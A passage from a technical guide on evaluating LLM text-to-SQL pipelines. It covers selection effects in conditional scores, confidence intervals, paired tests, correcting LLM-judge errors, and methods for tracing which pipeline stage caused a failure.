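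*Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on systems that filter and rank candidates in stages, describes a related effect called a composition shift. Selection changes how much each group counts towards the average but adds no new error within any group.

The lower score is still useful. Besides producing the 20 right results, the retry loop turned 35 errors into wrong data. A user of the version with retries gets more right answers but has less reason to trust any one of them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and a team needs both rates to decide.

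A conditional score can also reverse the order of two systems. In the Chicago crime experiments, Rao and colleagues compared a simple agent with a fuller one that had a router and a retry loop. With four examples in the prompt, they found:

| Agent | Queries that ran | Right data, all questions | Right data among queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.9% | 91.5% | 93% |
| Full | 91.7% | 87.5% | 95% |

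The last column again comes from division. The full agent scores higher there because its router turned away eight of the 96 questions, which removed them from its denominator. Those questions stayed in the simple agent's denominator, so any it got wrong lowered its score. Someone who chose the full agent for its 95% would get fewer correct results overall.

### Comparing two systems fairly

Two systems being compared should get the same questions, frozen data and time limit. A report should print the rates over all questions next to the conditional ones, so readers can see when a higher conditional score comes from answering fewer questions. The evaluator should also compute the data and faithfulness scores over the questions for which both systems' queries ran.

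Medical statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". A trial can't measure the later quality of life of patients who die, and if one treatment keeps more frail patients alive, its survivors may look less healthy on average. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) explains that a common remedy is to estimate the effect only among patients who would survive under either treatment. Nobody can observe that group directly, because each patient receives only one treatment, but an evaluator can identify the equivalent group of questions by running both systems on every question.

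For OpenMeter, the shared set is the 113 outputs that ran at the first attempt. Correctness on that set is 61% both with and without the loop, so the drop to 53% comes entirely from the added queries. The Chicago agents need to be compared on the 88 questions that the router accepted, because the totals alone don't show which agent is more accurate on them. The simple agent's accuracy on those 88 could be anywhere from 91% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the eight rejected questions it answered correctly, and the full agent's 95% falls within that range.

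The shared set can't replace the full results. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) warns that the average among these survivors doesn't fully assess a treatment, because it leaves out the treatment's effect on survival. The shared questions may also be very few or unusually easy. In the SAL tests, GPT-4o mini without schema information wrote only 12 queries that ran, so comparing it with a full version on shared questions would use at most 12 of the 500 questions. The evaluator should therefore report how many questions yielded a query that ran in both systems, in only one, and in neither.

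### How far chance could move a rate

A different set of 200 questions would have given a somewhat different result from 72%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if a team repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a pass rate *p* over *n* questions, the Wilson interval is the centre plus or minus the margin:

Centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

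Margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 144 of 200, the centre is 0.716 and the margin is 0.062, so the interval runs from 65% to 78%.

Many evaluations use the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which assumes a large sample and works badly near 100%. Lee and colleagues' sleep assistant passed all 30 simple questions, which gives a textbook margin of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. The Wilson interval has a lower bound of 89%, so the result is compatible with a failure on roughly one simple question in nine. Liu and colleagues used Wilson intervals for this reason when they audited the SynCA judge. People agreed with all 20 of Qwen's "minor issue" verdicts once they counted such queries as good, but the lower bound was only 83.9%.

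Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods of computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. They and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results at random. Both papers found that it understates uncertainty on small tests. Arawjo advises against using it below 100 questions, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15.

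Conditional scores need their own intervals because their denominators are smaller. The assistant was faithful in 27 of 30 cases with wrong data (interval 74% to 97%) and in 144 of 150 cases with right data (92% to 98%). The intervals overlap so much that the team shouldn't conclude that wrong data make the assistant less faithful.

The interval for end-to-end correctness should come directly from 144 of 200. Multiplying the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together for running, data and faithfulness gives 60% to 81%, which is too wide because the three estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low at once.

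### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one run may be misleading. Across OpenMeter's five runs of the small single-agent version with retries, the share of queries that executed had a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points. A team that tested it once could easily have seen 55% or 80%. This variation also makes the exact size of the selection effect in that test uncertain.

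Five runs of 49 questions still cover only 49 separate questions. The Chicago router rejected the same eight questions every time, so the later runs added no evidence about how it would treat new ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that kept repeated trials of one condition together were typically 4.1 times as wide as those that treated every trial as independent.

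A simple approach is to average each question's marks over the runs, average the results over the questions, and use the number of questions, not outputs, as *n* in the Wilson formula. The interval may then be slightly too wide, but repeating the questions can't make it too narrow. The report should give the spread between runs separately. It should also state how many questions passed in every run, because an average of 72% could come from an assistant that always answers the same 144 questions correctly or from one that gets every question right about seven times in ten.

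Related questions cause a similar problem. Martín-Abellán and Kröll made their 62 questions from 39 templates, and a system that misreads one template may fail every question based on it. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate at every test size. A team without a statistician can avoid most of this problem by writing more varied questions instead of more versions of the same ones.

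### Testing whether a new version is better

Suppose a new prompt raises the number of right answers from 144 to 154 out of 200. The separate confidence intervals are 65% to 78% and 71% to 82%. Their overlap doesn't show whether the new prompt is better, because both versions answered the same questions, and the same ones were probably hard for both.

A paired test uses only the questions on which the versions differ. If the prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p for pass-or-fail scores on small tests:

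| New version | Fixed | Broke | Net gain | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Many changes | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.24 |

Both rows show the same gain, but only the gain in the row with few changes would be surprising if the prompts were equally good. The version in the other row also broke 30 answers that used to be right, and the team would want to examine those whatever the test result. Liu and colleagues also used McNemar's test to compare Qwen with Opus.

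For data correctness and faithfulness, the paired test applies only to questions that both versions ran. A team that tries many versions also needs to correct for the number of comparisons. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. At the usual 0.05 threshold, about 39 of those pairs would seem to differ even if all the combinations were equally good.

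### Correcting a pass rate for judge errors

The intervals so far assume that every mark is right. When a language model scores intent or faithfulness, its mistakes shift the pass rate, and adding questions doesn't remove the shift. Two error measures determine its size. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge passes some good outputs and some bad ones, so:

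Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

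The SynCA pipeline's original judge, GPT-4o mini, is an extreme case. On Liu and colleagues' 234 hard cases, it had a sensitivity of 0.229 (44 ÷ 192) and a specificity of 0.857 (36 ÷ 42). With these error rates, a pipeline in which 82% of queries were good would get a reported score of about 21% (0.82 × 0.229 + 0.18 × 0.143).

The formula turns that 21% back into 82%, but a team couldn't rely on the result. The denominator is only 0.229 + 0.857 − 1 = 0.086, so small changes in the observed rate have a large effect. With this judge, a pipeline with no good queries would score 14% and a perfect one 23%. An observed 20% would mean a true rate of 66%, and an observed 22% would mean 89%. The specificity also comes from just 42 bad queries, and its Wilson interval extends down to 72%, below the 77% at which the denominator would be zero. These error rates apply only to the hard cases, so a team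 shouldn't use them to correct the judge's everyday scores.

The correction is stable with a better judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had raised similar points, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is then 0.84, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by only 1.2 points.

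The human labels add uncertainty too, because the evaluator has only estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* outputs, and *t* is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *a* is measured on *m*₁ good outputs, and the specificity *b* on *m*₀ bad ones. The squared denominator makes the interval very wide when the judge is poor.

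Suppose that GPT-5.4 mini, instead of people, scores intent on the 200 sleep questions and passes 168 queries, or 84%. On the SynCA cases, it passed 183 of 192 good queries and flagged 27 of 42 bad ones. If those error rates applied to the sleep questions, the corrected intent score would be 81%, with an interval of about 69% to 91% after Lee, Zeng and colleagues' small-sample adjustments. If people read all 200 queries, the interval would be 74% to 85%, half as wide, and would require fewer labels than the 234 used to measure GPT-5.4 mini's error rates.

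Correction therefore makes most sense when the team can use the same error rates for many tests or for heavy live traffic. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

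### When a judge treats two systems differently

A judge with the same error rates for both versions of a pipeline shrinks the observed gap between them. The observed gap equals the true gap times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so with GPT-5.4 mini's error rates, a true gain of ten points would appear as six. The better version still scores higher, apart from random variation.

A judge whose error rates differ between two models can reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But one judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a denominator of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error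 rates measured on only one of them widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about tests of product changes, where more tasks reduce random error but not this distortion.

Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and treating a clear difference between their denominators as a warning. A new prompt that makes a text-to-query pipeline's answers longer could by itself change how the judge marks them. The labelled answers should also come from the same kind of cases as those in the score's denominator. A judge that marks faithfulness may err at different rates on answers based on right data and answers based on wrong data, so correcting the 144 of 150 requires labelled answers based on right data.

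Another method compares the judge with people on a random sample of the same system's outputs. Suppose the judge passes 84% of 200 queries and people check 50 of them. If people pass 80% of those 50 and the judge passes 86%, the judge's pass rate is six points too high, and the corrected rate for the full set is 78%. Refined versions of this method, known as prediction-powered inference, give the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. In Fiedler's biology test, one such version put Gemma ahead, although by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The method depends on the sample being random. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample's true pass rate differs from the test's.

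Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false findings at every realistic level of agreement. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as "almost perfect".

### A model results table

The printed results need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and recompute each rate. That includes the versions of the test set, model and prompt, the time limit, the number of runs, and who scored intent and faithfulness. If a judge did, the report should give its sensitivity and specificity, the number of human labels behind them, and both the raw and corrected rates. For the sleep assistant, with one run and human scoring, the table would be:

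| Score | Denominator | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable query rate | All questions | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| Intent match | All questions | 161 of 200 | 80.5% | 74–85% |
| Execution accuracy | All questions | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69–80% |
| End-to-end correctness | All questions | 144 of 200 | 72% | 65–78% |
| Data correctness | Queries that ran | 150 of 180 | 83.3% | 77–88% |
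| Faithfulness | Queries that ran | 171 of 180 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Faithfulness to right data | Queries with right data | 144 of 150 | 96% | 92–98% |
| Faithfulness to wrong data | Queries with wrong data | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |

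## Finding the stage where a failure began

Of the sleep assistant's 200 test questions, 56 ended without a right answer. The overall rates don't identify what to repair, because one fault can lower several scores. The combination of marks on each question is a better clue:

| R | I | D | F | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | The pipeline refused a valid question | Read the routing decision |
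| 0 | 1 | – | – | An error in the query's form, or a timeout | Read the database's message, and rerun timeouts without the limit |
| 0 | 0 | – | – | A misread question or missing schema information, on top of the error | Correct the error by hand and see what the query returns |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A misread question | Find which part of the intent failed: measure, period, filters or comparison |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A lucky match, or an intent mark that is too strict | Rerun the query on an altered copy of the data |
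| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A lucky match, and a separate fault in the answer | Do the same, and check the answer against the rows |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Duplicates, stale data, a cut-off result or a faulty gold query | Run both queries on the frozen copy and compare the rows |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A fault in the answer | Check which rows the model received |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | At least two faults | Have the model write an answer from the gold result |
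| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None visible | Read a random sample for false passes |

One mistaken mark can lead to the wrong row. For example, if the gold query is faulty, the model can appear to have misread the question even though its query is correct. The marks are worth confirming on a few cases before acting on a pattern.

### Why wrong data need another explanation

Data correctness has its own score, but it isn't an independent stage. A model makes choices when it writes the query and again when it writes the answer, but the database only executes the query in between. Given the same query, data and settings, it returns the same rows, except in a few cases such as queries that read the clock or take the first ten rows without sorting them. When D = 0, the cause must therefore be in the query, the stored data, the handling of the rows after the database returned them, or the reference.

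If the query matches the intent, these are the main suspects:

| Possible cause | Check | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records | Count the rows for each night | The table, or a rule in the prompt |
| Stale data | Compare the latest record with the one in the frozen copy | The process that updates the data |
| Cut-off result | Compare the number of rows with the pipeline's row limit | The limit |
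| Faulty gold query | Have someone review both queries without labels | The test set |
| Comparison too strict | Put the two results side by side | The comparison rule |

A cut-off result can cause different scores to fail, depending on where the evaluator records the rows. If the pipeline drops rows before that point, D fails. If it drops them between that point and the answer-writing model, D passes and F fails.

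The intent mark may also have been too high. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about gene expression where the model averaged the values and then took the logarithm. The convention in that field is to take the logarithms first and then average them, which gives a different number. Someone who checks only that the query uses the right column, filters and functions could pass it.

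SAGE's duplicate-device failure is a good test of this argument because Lee and colleagues classified it as an intent failure, although the user had asked nothing about devices. In the running example, the team could correct the doubled total either by adding a device filter to the query or by keeping one record per night in the table and running the original query unchanged.

The intent statement determines which score fails. If it specifies one device per night, the query omits a required filter and I = 0. If it doesn't mention devices, the query matches the user's request exactly, so I = 1 and only D fails. The database worked correctly in both cases. Classifying this as an intent failure is therefore reasonable if the assistant had a rule about devices, and it is consistent with the SAGE paper, which reports no data retrieval failures.

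But the label affects where a team looks for a repair. A team that sees "intent" may change the prompt, and the model would then have to apply the device rule correctly in every query it writes. Cleaning the table would protect all queries at once. The evaluator can direct the team to the table by recording "duplicate records" as the cause next to the marks.

### Blaming the earliest failure

Evaluators commonly assign each failure to the earliest stage that failed, because later stages received bad input and may have failed only for that reason.

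The rule is much older than text-to-query pipelines. *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System* (Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues, 2003) applied it to a system that searched about a million documents for short answers. Its ten modules ran in sequence: five analysed the question, two retrieved passages and three produced the answer. The researchers tested the system on 1,460 questions and inspected the record of each error to identify the first module that had prevented the right answer.

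The module that identified the expected type of answer, such as a person or a sum of money, caused 36.4% of the errors. Missing related search words caused another 25.7%. For the question "What is the murder rate in Windsor, Ontario?", the system didn't search for "homicide" and missed the passage with the answer. The three answer modules together caused only 18.7%.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, used the same logic to study web searches by language models, in a version of the paper that reports tests from August 2026. Annotators sorted a sample of wrong answers into three categories:

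- The model wrote a poor search query.
- The query was good, but the sources were outdated or inadequate.
- The query and sources were good, but the answer didn't reflect them.

Each failure is attributed to the first step that went wrong, so it has only one cause. For Claude Haiku 4.5, poor queries caused 57.8% of the failures on questions about older facts, and poor sources caused 27.5%. On questions about recent changes, poor sources caused 47.9% and poor queries 39.4%. A diagnosis based on one type of question may therefore not apply to another.

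The remaining 12.7% of Haiku's failures on recent changes were in the answer itself. Because this is a share of failures, it doesn't directly measure how reliably Haiku writes answers. Kale's other figures imply that Haiku ran searches for about 262 of the 288 questions and answered about 175 of those correctly and 87 incorrectly. If 12.7% of the 87 failed in the answer, that is about 11 cases. Assuming all the correct answers came from good searches, about 186 cases reached the last step with good sources, and roughly 6% of them failed there.

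For the sleep assistant, the result of the rule depends on which score comes first. The database can't run a query until the model has interpreted the question, so there is a case for checking intent before running. Assume that the six answers that misreported right data all came from queries with matching intent. The 56 failures then divide as follows:

| Earliest failure | Running checked first | Intent checked first |
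|---|---|---|
| Running | 20 | 14 |
| Intent | 24 | 30 |
| Data | 6 | 6 |
| Answer | 6 | 6 |

Six queries missed the intent and also failed to run. They count as running failures in one column and intent failures in the other, so a report that uses the rule should state the order in which the stages are checked.

### When causes overlap

The earliest failure may not have caused the wrong answer. Suppose the assistant extends "this week" to Sunday, still gets the right averages of 80 and 70, and then writes "down 10 minutes". The marks are I = 0, D = 1 and F = 0, so the rule attributes the error to the dates, even though correcting them would leave the user with the same wrong answer.

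Hao and colleagues dealt with overlap by recording every type of error in each case. They examined their own system, DSR-SQL, which builds a query in steps and checks the result of each step before continuing. The system failed 70 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public gold queries, and they read all 70 failures. They report that one error often leads to another. For example, the system sometimes chose the wrong table because it had already misunderstood the question.

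Faulty query logic made up 27.11% of the errors and misunderstood intent 26.22%. These percentages are consistent with 61 and 59 labels out of 225. That would be about three labels per failed question, so the percentages are not shares of questions. Some labels may also reflect faulty references, since Jin and colleagues found problems in most of the questions with public gold queries.

Recording every error preserves information that the earliest-failure rule discards, but it doesn't show which repair would produce a right answer. A case with three error labels might need three repairs, or one repair might fix all three errors.

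Feedback loops can make it unclear which error came first. Moldovan and colleagues analyzed their modules in a simplified version of their system without feedback loops, because loops make errors much harder to trace. In DSR-SQL, for example, when an intermediate query returned nothing, the model sometimes wrongly treated the data as missing and went on to write a query for a different question. The final query doesn't match the user's intent, even though the model may have interpreted the question correctly at first. To trace such failures, an evaluator needs to save every attempt, including those the pipeline discarded.

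### How the main failing stage changes with the model

A diagnosis also applies only to the model tested. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects tables and columns, fetches data with SQL, and finishes the analysis in Python. With DeepSeek V3.2, the largest group of failures was in data fetching, at 27.6% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors of that kind, and its largest group was in the Python analysis, at 21.4%.

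Part of this shift is expected, because the final analysis stage can only fail visibly when the earlier stages have delivered usable data. A model that fetches data better therefore gives the analysis more chances to fail. A team that rewrote its data-fetching prompts for DeepSeek and then switched to Claude might find that it had worked on the wrong stage.

Yang and colleagues also combined models, using Claude to select tables and columns and another model for the later stages. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the shares of questions with the right result were:

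| Selects tables and columns | Does the rest | Right results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | GLM-5 | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5 | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% |

GLM-5 and DeepSeek started with about the same score, but using Claude's better table selection added almost 12 points for GLM-5 and less than 3 for DeepSeek. Having Claude handle the later stages as well added another 17 points to the DeepSeek combination. This is consistent with the error counts, in which most of DeepSeek's failures came after table selection.

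### Replacing one stage's output

The ProSPy comparison swaps in a better model, which can still make mistakes. Stage substitution instead replaces a stage's output with a known-good one and reruns every later stage. If the final answer becomes right, fixing that stage would have been enough. If it stays wrong, a later stage also has a fault. Hou and colleagues tested TA-SQL this way by giving it exactly the right tables.

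Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed the method into a way of planning repairs. They credit earlier researchers with replacing components with human input to measure each one's effect. They tested their method on a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate captions from that list without seeing the picture, and a ranker chose the best one.

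Paid online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 photographs, the system ran again with the corrections, and workers rated the new captions:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Word list | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Caption writing | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Ranking | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the ranking helped more than correcting the word list, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The gains from making each correction separately add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the 29.1 from making all three together.

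Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed "computer" from the word list. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, so the new caption mentioned a person instead. Only rerunning the later stages reveals effects like this. All the corrections together cost $1,850, nearly half of it for checking the candidate captions.

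Substitution is much cheaper for a text-to-query pipeline, because the test set already contains the gold queries. In the 200-question example, assume that the assistant's 96% faithfulness to right data would also hold for the 50 questions where the data were wrong or missing. The substitutions then give these results:

| What the evaluator replaces | Right answers | End-to-end correctness | Gain in points |
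|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 | 72% | – |
| Written answers, with perfect reports of the returned data | 150 | 75% | 3 |
| Generated queries, with gold queries | 192 | 96% | 24 |
| Both | 200 | 100% | 28 |

The separate gains add up to 27 points, one less than the gain from making both substitutions together. With gold queries alone, the assistant would misreport correct data for about two of the 50 questions. Those questions need both repairs, so neither substitution fixes them on its own.

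The substitution also shows that a better retry loop could add just under 7 points, less than the 10 a team might expect from the executable query rate. Twenty queries failed to run, but only 14 of them had the right intent. If all 14 returned the right data, the assistant would report about 13 of them faithfully. The other six would run but answer the wrong question, though one might occasionally return the right data by chance. Correcting the intent of the 24 queries that ran but missed the question and returned wrong data could add more, up to about 11.5 points.

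These gains are upper limits, because no prompt will make the model write the gold query every time. Nushi and colleagues suggest simulating a more realistic repair by making only some of the corrections. If the team expects a new date module to fix half of the wrong periods, it can correct a random half, leave the rest unchanged, and rerun the pipeline.

A gold query also produces D = 1 by definition, even if it is faulty. Six questions in the example had matching intent but wrong data, and they account for almost 3 of the 24 points. If their gold queries are wrong, no change to the pipeline can recover those points, and the assistant's original answers may have been right. The team should review these gold queries before substituting them.

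### Why a rerun needs a control

A model's output varies between runs, so an answer can become right for reasons unrelated to the substitution. Suppose the assistant has a 4% chance of misreporting any correct result. If the team changes the answer prompt and reruns the six misreported answers, nearly all will come out right, as they would have with the old prompt.

Rerunning the same cases from the same point with nothing changed shows how many would succeed by chance. If 18 of 20 failed questions succeed with gold queries, and 11 succeed when the query-writing step is simply rerun, only the difference of 7 is evidence that the gold queries helped. Repeating each rerun several times makes the comparison more reliable. The database step doesn't need repeats if the data and date are fixed.

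Plain reruns can't locate a fault that occurs every time. The Chicago router always rejected certain valid questions, so rerunning it would not have changed the result. To identify the router as the cause, an evaluator would have had to replace its output with a known-good one, here the decision to accept the question.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Substituting gold queries works for stages that have references, but agents that take dozens of steps usually have no references for individual steps. Several methods published in 2026 instead change one step of a failed run, replay the steps after it and test whether the outcome changes.

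*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections for each step. The method inserts each correction and replays the later steps. If any of the three turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. When several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the least text.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of problems, from school arithmetic to medical web searches. The rate was 52.4% for arithmetic and 21.9% for difficult web questions. On those web questions, the agent had often not found the information it needed, and correcting a single step could not supply it.

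The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Only the programming problems were actually replayed. For the other three sets, a language model predicted or judged whether the changed run would succeed. A manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two web sets confirmed 91% and 86% of the clear cases. The counts for the programming problems are also inconsistent, because the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems.

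The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals on the difficult web questions fell from 63% to 41%. Text-to-query evaluation carries the same risk, because a model that sees the gold result of 80 and 70 can produce a query that returns those numbers without correcting the mistake.

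The main tests cost about $85 in model calls. Including the original runs, each successful repair cost an average of 5 cents for programming and 51 cents for difficult web questions. When Bonagiri and colleagues repeated the method three times on the same 12 arithmetic failures, it repaired seven, eight and six of them. That range, from 50% to 67%, is wide for a team that wants to compare two repairs, although they describe the results as stable.

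Counting a step as responsible after one success in three attempts also lets a lucky replay make that step look like the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead measures how often the outcome changes. The method keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the same model make one decision again, and replays the rest of the run many times. It then compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

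This creates a difficulty, because repeating one decision also repeats every decision after it. Suppose that the sleep assistant chose the table, wrote a query that divided this week's total by seven, and reported "down 36 minutes". Replaying the run 20 times from each step might give:

| Step repeated | Later steps also repeated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of table | Query and answer | 12 of 20 |
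| Query | Answer | 12 of 20 |
| Answer | None | 0 of 20 |

The assistant had chosen the right table, so repeating that choice helped only because the model then wrote a new query. This makes the choice of table appear to matter as much as the query. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose repetition still makes a clear difference, which here is the query. Repeating later steps made no clear difference because the assistant was already working with the wrong data.

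Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the cause the other way round, as the earliest step whose correction rescues the run. Under that definition, the choice of table could take the blame if a replay from there happened to succeed. HPFA reduces this risk by comparing the failed run with a successful one:

1. It runs the same question up to eight times, until it has one success and one failure.
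2. A language model splits both runs into steps, matches the steps that do the same thing, and maps which steps depend on which.
3. The method works backward from the successful answer to the last point that both runs share.
4. It corrects the failed run's steps after that point, one at a time, and replays the run after each correction.
5. If none of the corrections works, it moves back to an earlier shared point.

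For the sleep question, both runs would choose the same table, so the search would start with the query. In practice, HPFA also stops at the first correction that works. Because it starts near the end of the run, correcting an earlier step might also have fixed the run.

After five rounds, HPFA found a successful correction for 64.6% of failed runs on competition mathematics problems, compared with 30.9% for the better of two older methods. On two sets of programming problems, it reached 53.4% and 23.0%, compared with at most 16.8% and 5.8% for the older methods. HPFA also found more causes than the older methods at similar running times. Zhu and colleagues don't report prices.

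The map of dependencies helped only on longer runs. It raised scores by 18.6 points on programming problems, which took about 18 steps per run, but lowered them by 4.5 points on school arithmetic, which took about eight. In a text-to-query pipeline with four or five stages, most of the benefit would probably come from comparing the failed run with a successful one. But that comparison is possible only for questions the pipeline sometimes gets right, so it can't be used for faults that occur every time.

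### Splitting the blame between two stages

Sometimes a run fails only because two steps both went wrong, and correcting either one would have fixed it. Testing the steps one at a time then assigns full blame to each. In other cases, neither correction works alone, so this method blames neither stage. The two sleep questions, for example, need both a better query and a better answer.

Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide such effects among the corrections. The method adds the corrections in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The 200-question example has two possible orders. Gold queries add 24 points when added first and 25 when added after the perfect answers, so their share is 24.5. Perfect answers add 3 points when added first and 4 when added second, so their share is 3.5. The shares add up to the full 28 points.

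With two stages, this takes a minute by hand. The number of combinations doubles with each added stage, so Shah's software samples the orders at random within a fixed budget. In an artificial test where a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the software assigned those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step a share of about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

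Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial cases with known causes, and gives no cost figures. Shah also warns that hosted models may not reproduce a run even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the calculations vary with how the server groups requests. A local model with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. Replay is unsuitable for actions with real effects, such as issuing refunds, but a text-to-query pipeline can repeat a read-only query without changing anything.

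### Asking a judge to name the faulty step

A quicker method would be to show a language model the record of a failed run and ask where it went wrong. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% (14.2% in Bonagiri and colleagues) for the best such judge on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents. Those models are now old, and they had to find the exact step in a long record. Picking one of four pipeline stages is much easier, since a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

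More recently, Zhu and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B identify the step where it went wrong and try again. It then solved 11.9% of the competition problems that it had failed. When another model, trained on causes that HPFA had found, identified the step, Qwen3-8B solved 19.3%. These figures measure successful repairs, so they aren't comparable with the 14%, but they suggest that repairs succeed more often with better information about where a run failed.

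A judge can also use evidence that the Who&When judges did not have, such as the four marks, the gold query and both results, but its verdict is still only a hypothesis. For fault (d), it might attribute the failure to the query because the answer says "down", but one run of the gold query would show that the data were right. A team can use a judge to sort hundreds of failures into groups and then test a sample from each group by substitution.

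### A working order

For the 200-question example, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Read the patterns.** Count each combination of marks separately for simple, comparative and other types of question. The largest failing group is the 24 queries that ran, missed the intent and returned wrong data.
2. **Sample cases.** Read about ten cases from that group and all of the smaller ones. Start with the six that matched the intent but returned wrong data, because a faulty reference would affect every later step. Include the nine lucky matches, which don't appear among the 56 failures.
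3. **Substitute.** Run the gold queries and have the model write new answers from the results. Only the 50 questions without right data need this, or 250 short model calls with five repeats each. Rerun the same questions from the query-writing step without any change as a control. Then correct one part of the intent at a time, such as the period, to see which part accounts for the gain.
4. **Repair one stage.** Choose the repair by its likely gain and its cost. A date module that recovers 8 points may be a better first project than a retry loop that can recover at most 7, but the loop may take an afternoon. Keep some questions out of this work, so that the next test includes cases that the team didn't use to design the repair.
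5. **Re-test every stage.** Compare each question's marks before and after, and count what the repair broke as well as what it fixed. Run the substitutions again, since the main failing stage may have moved.

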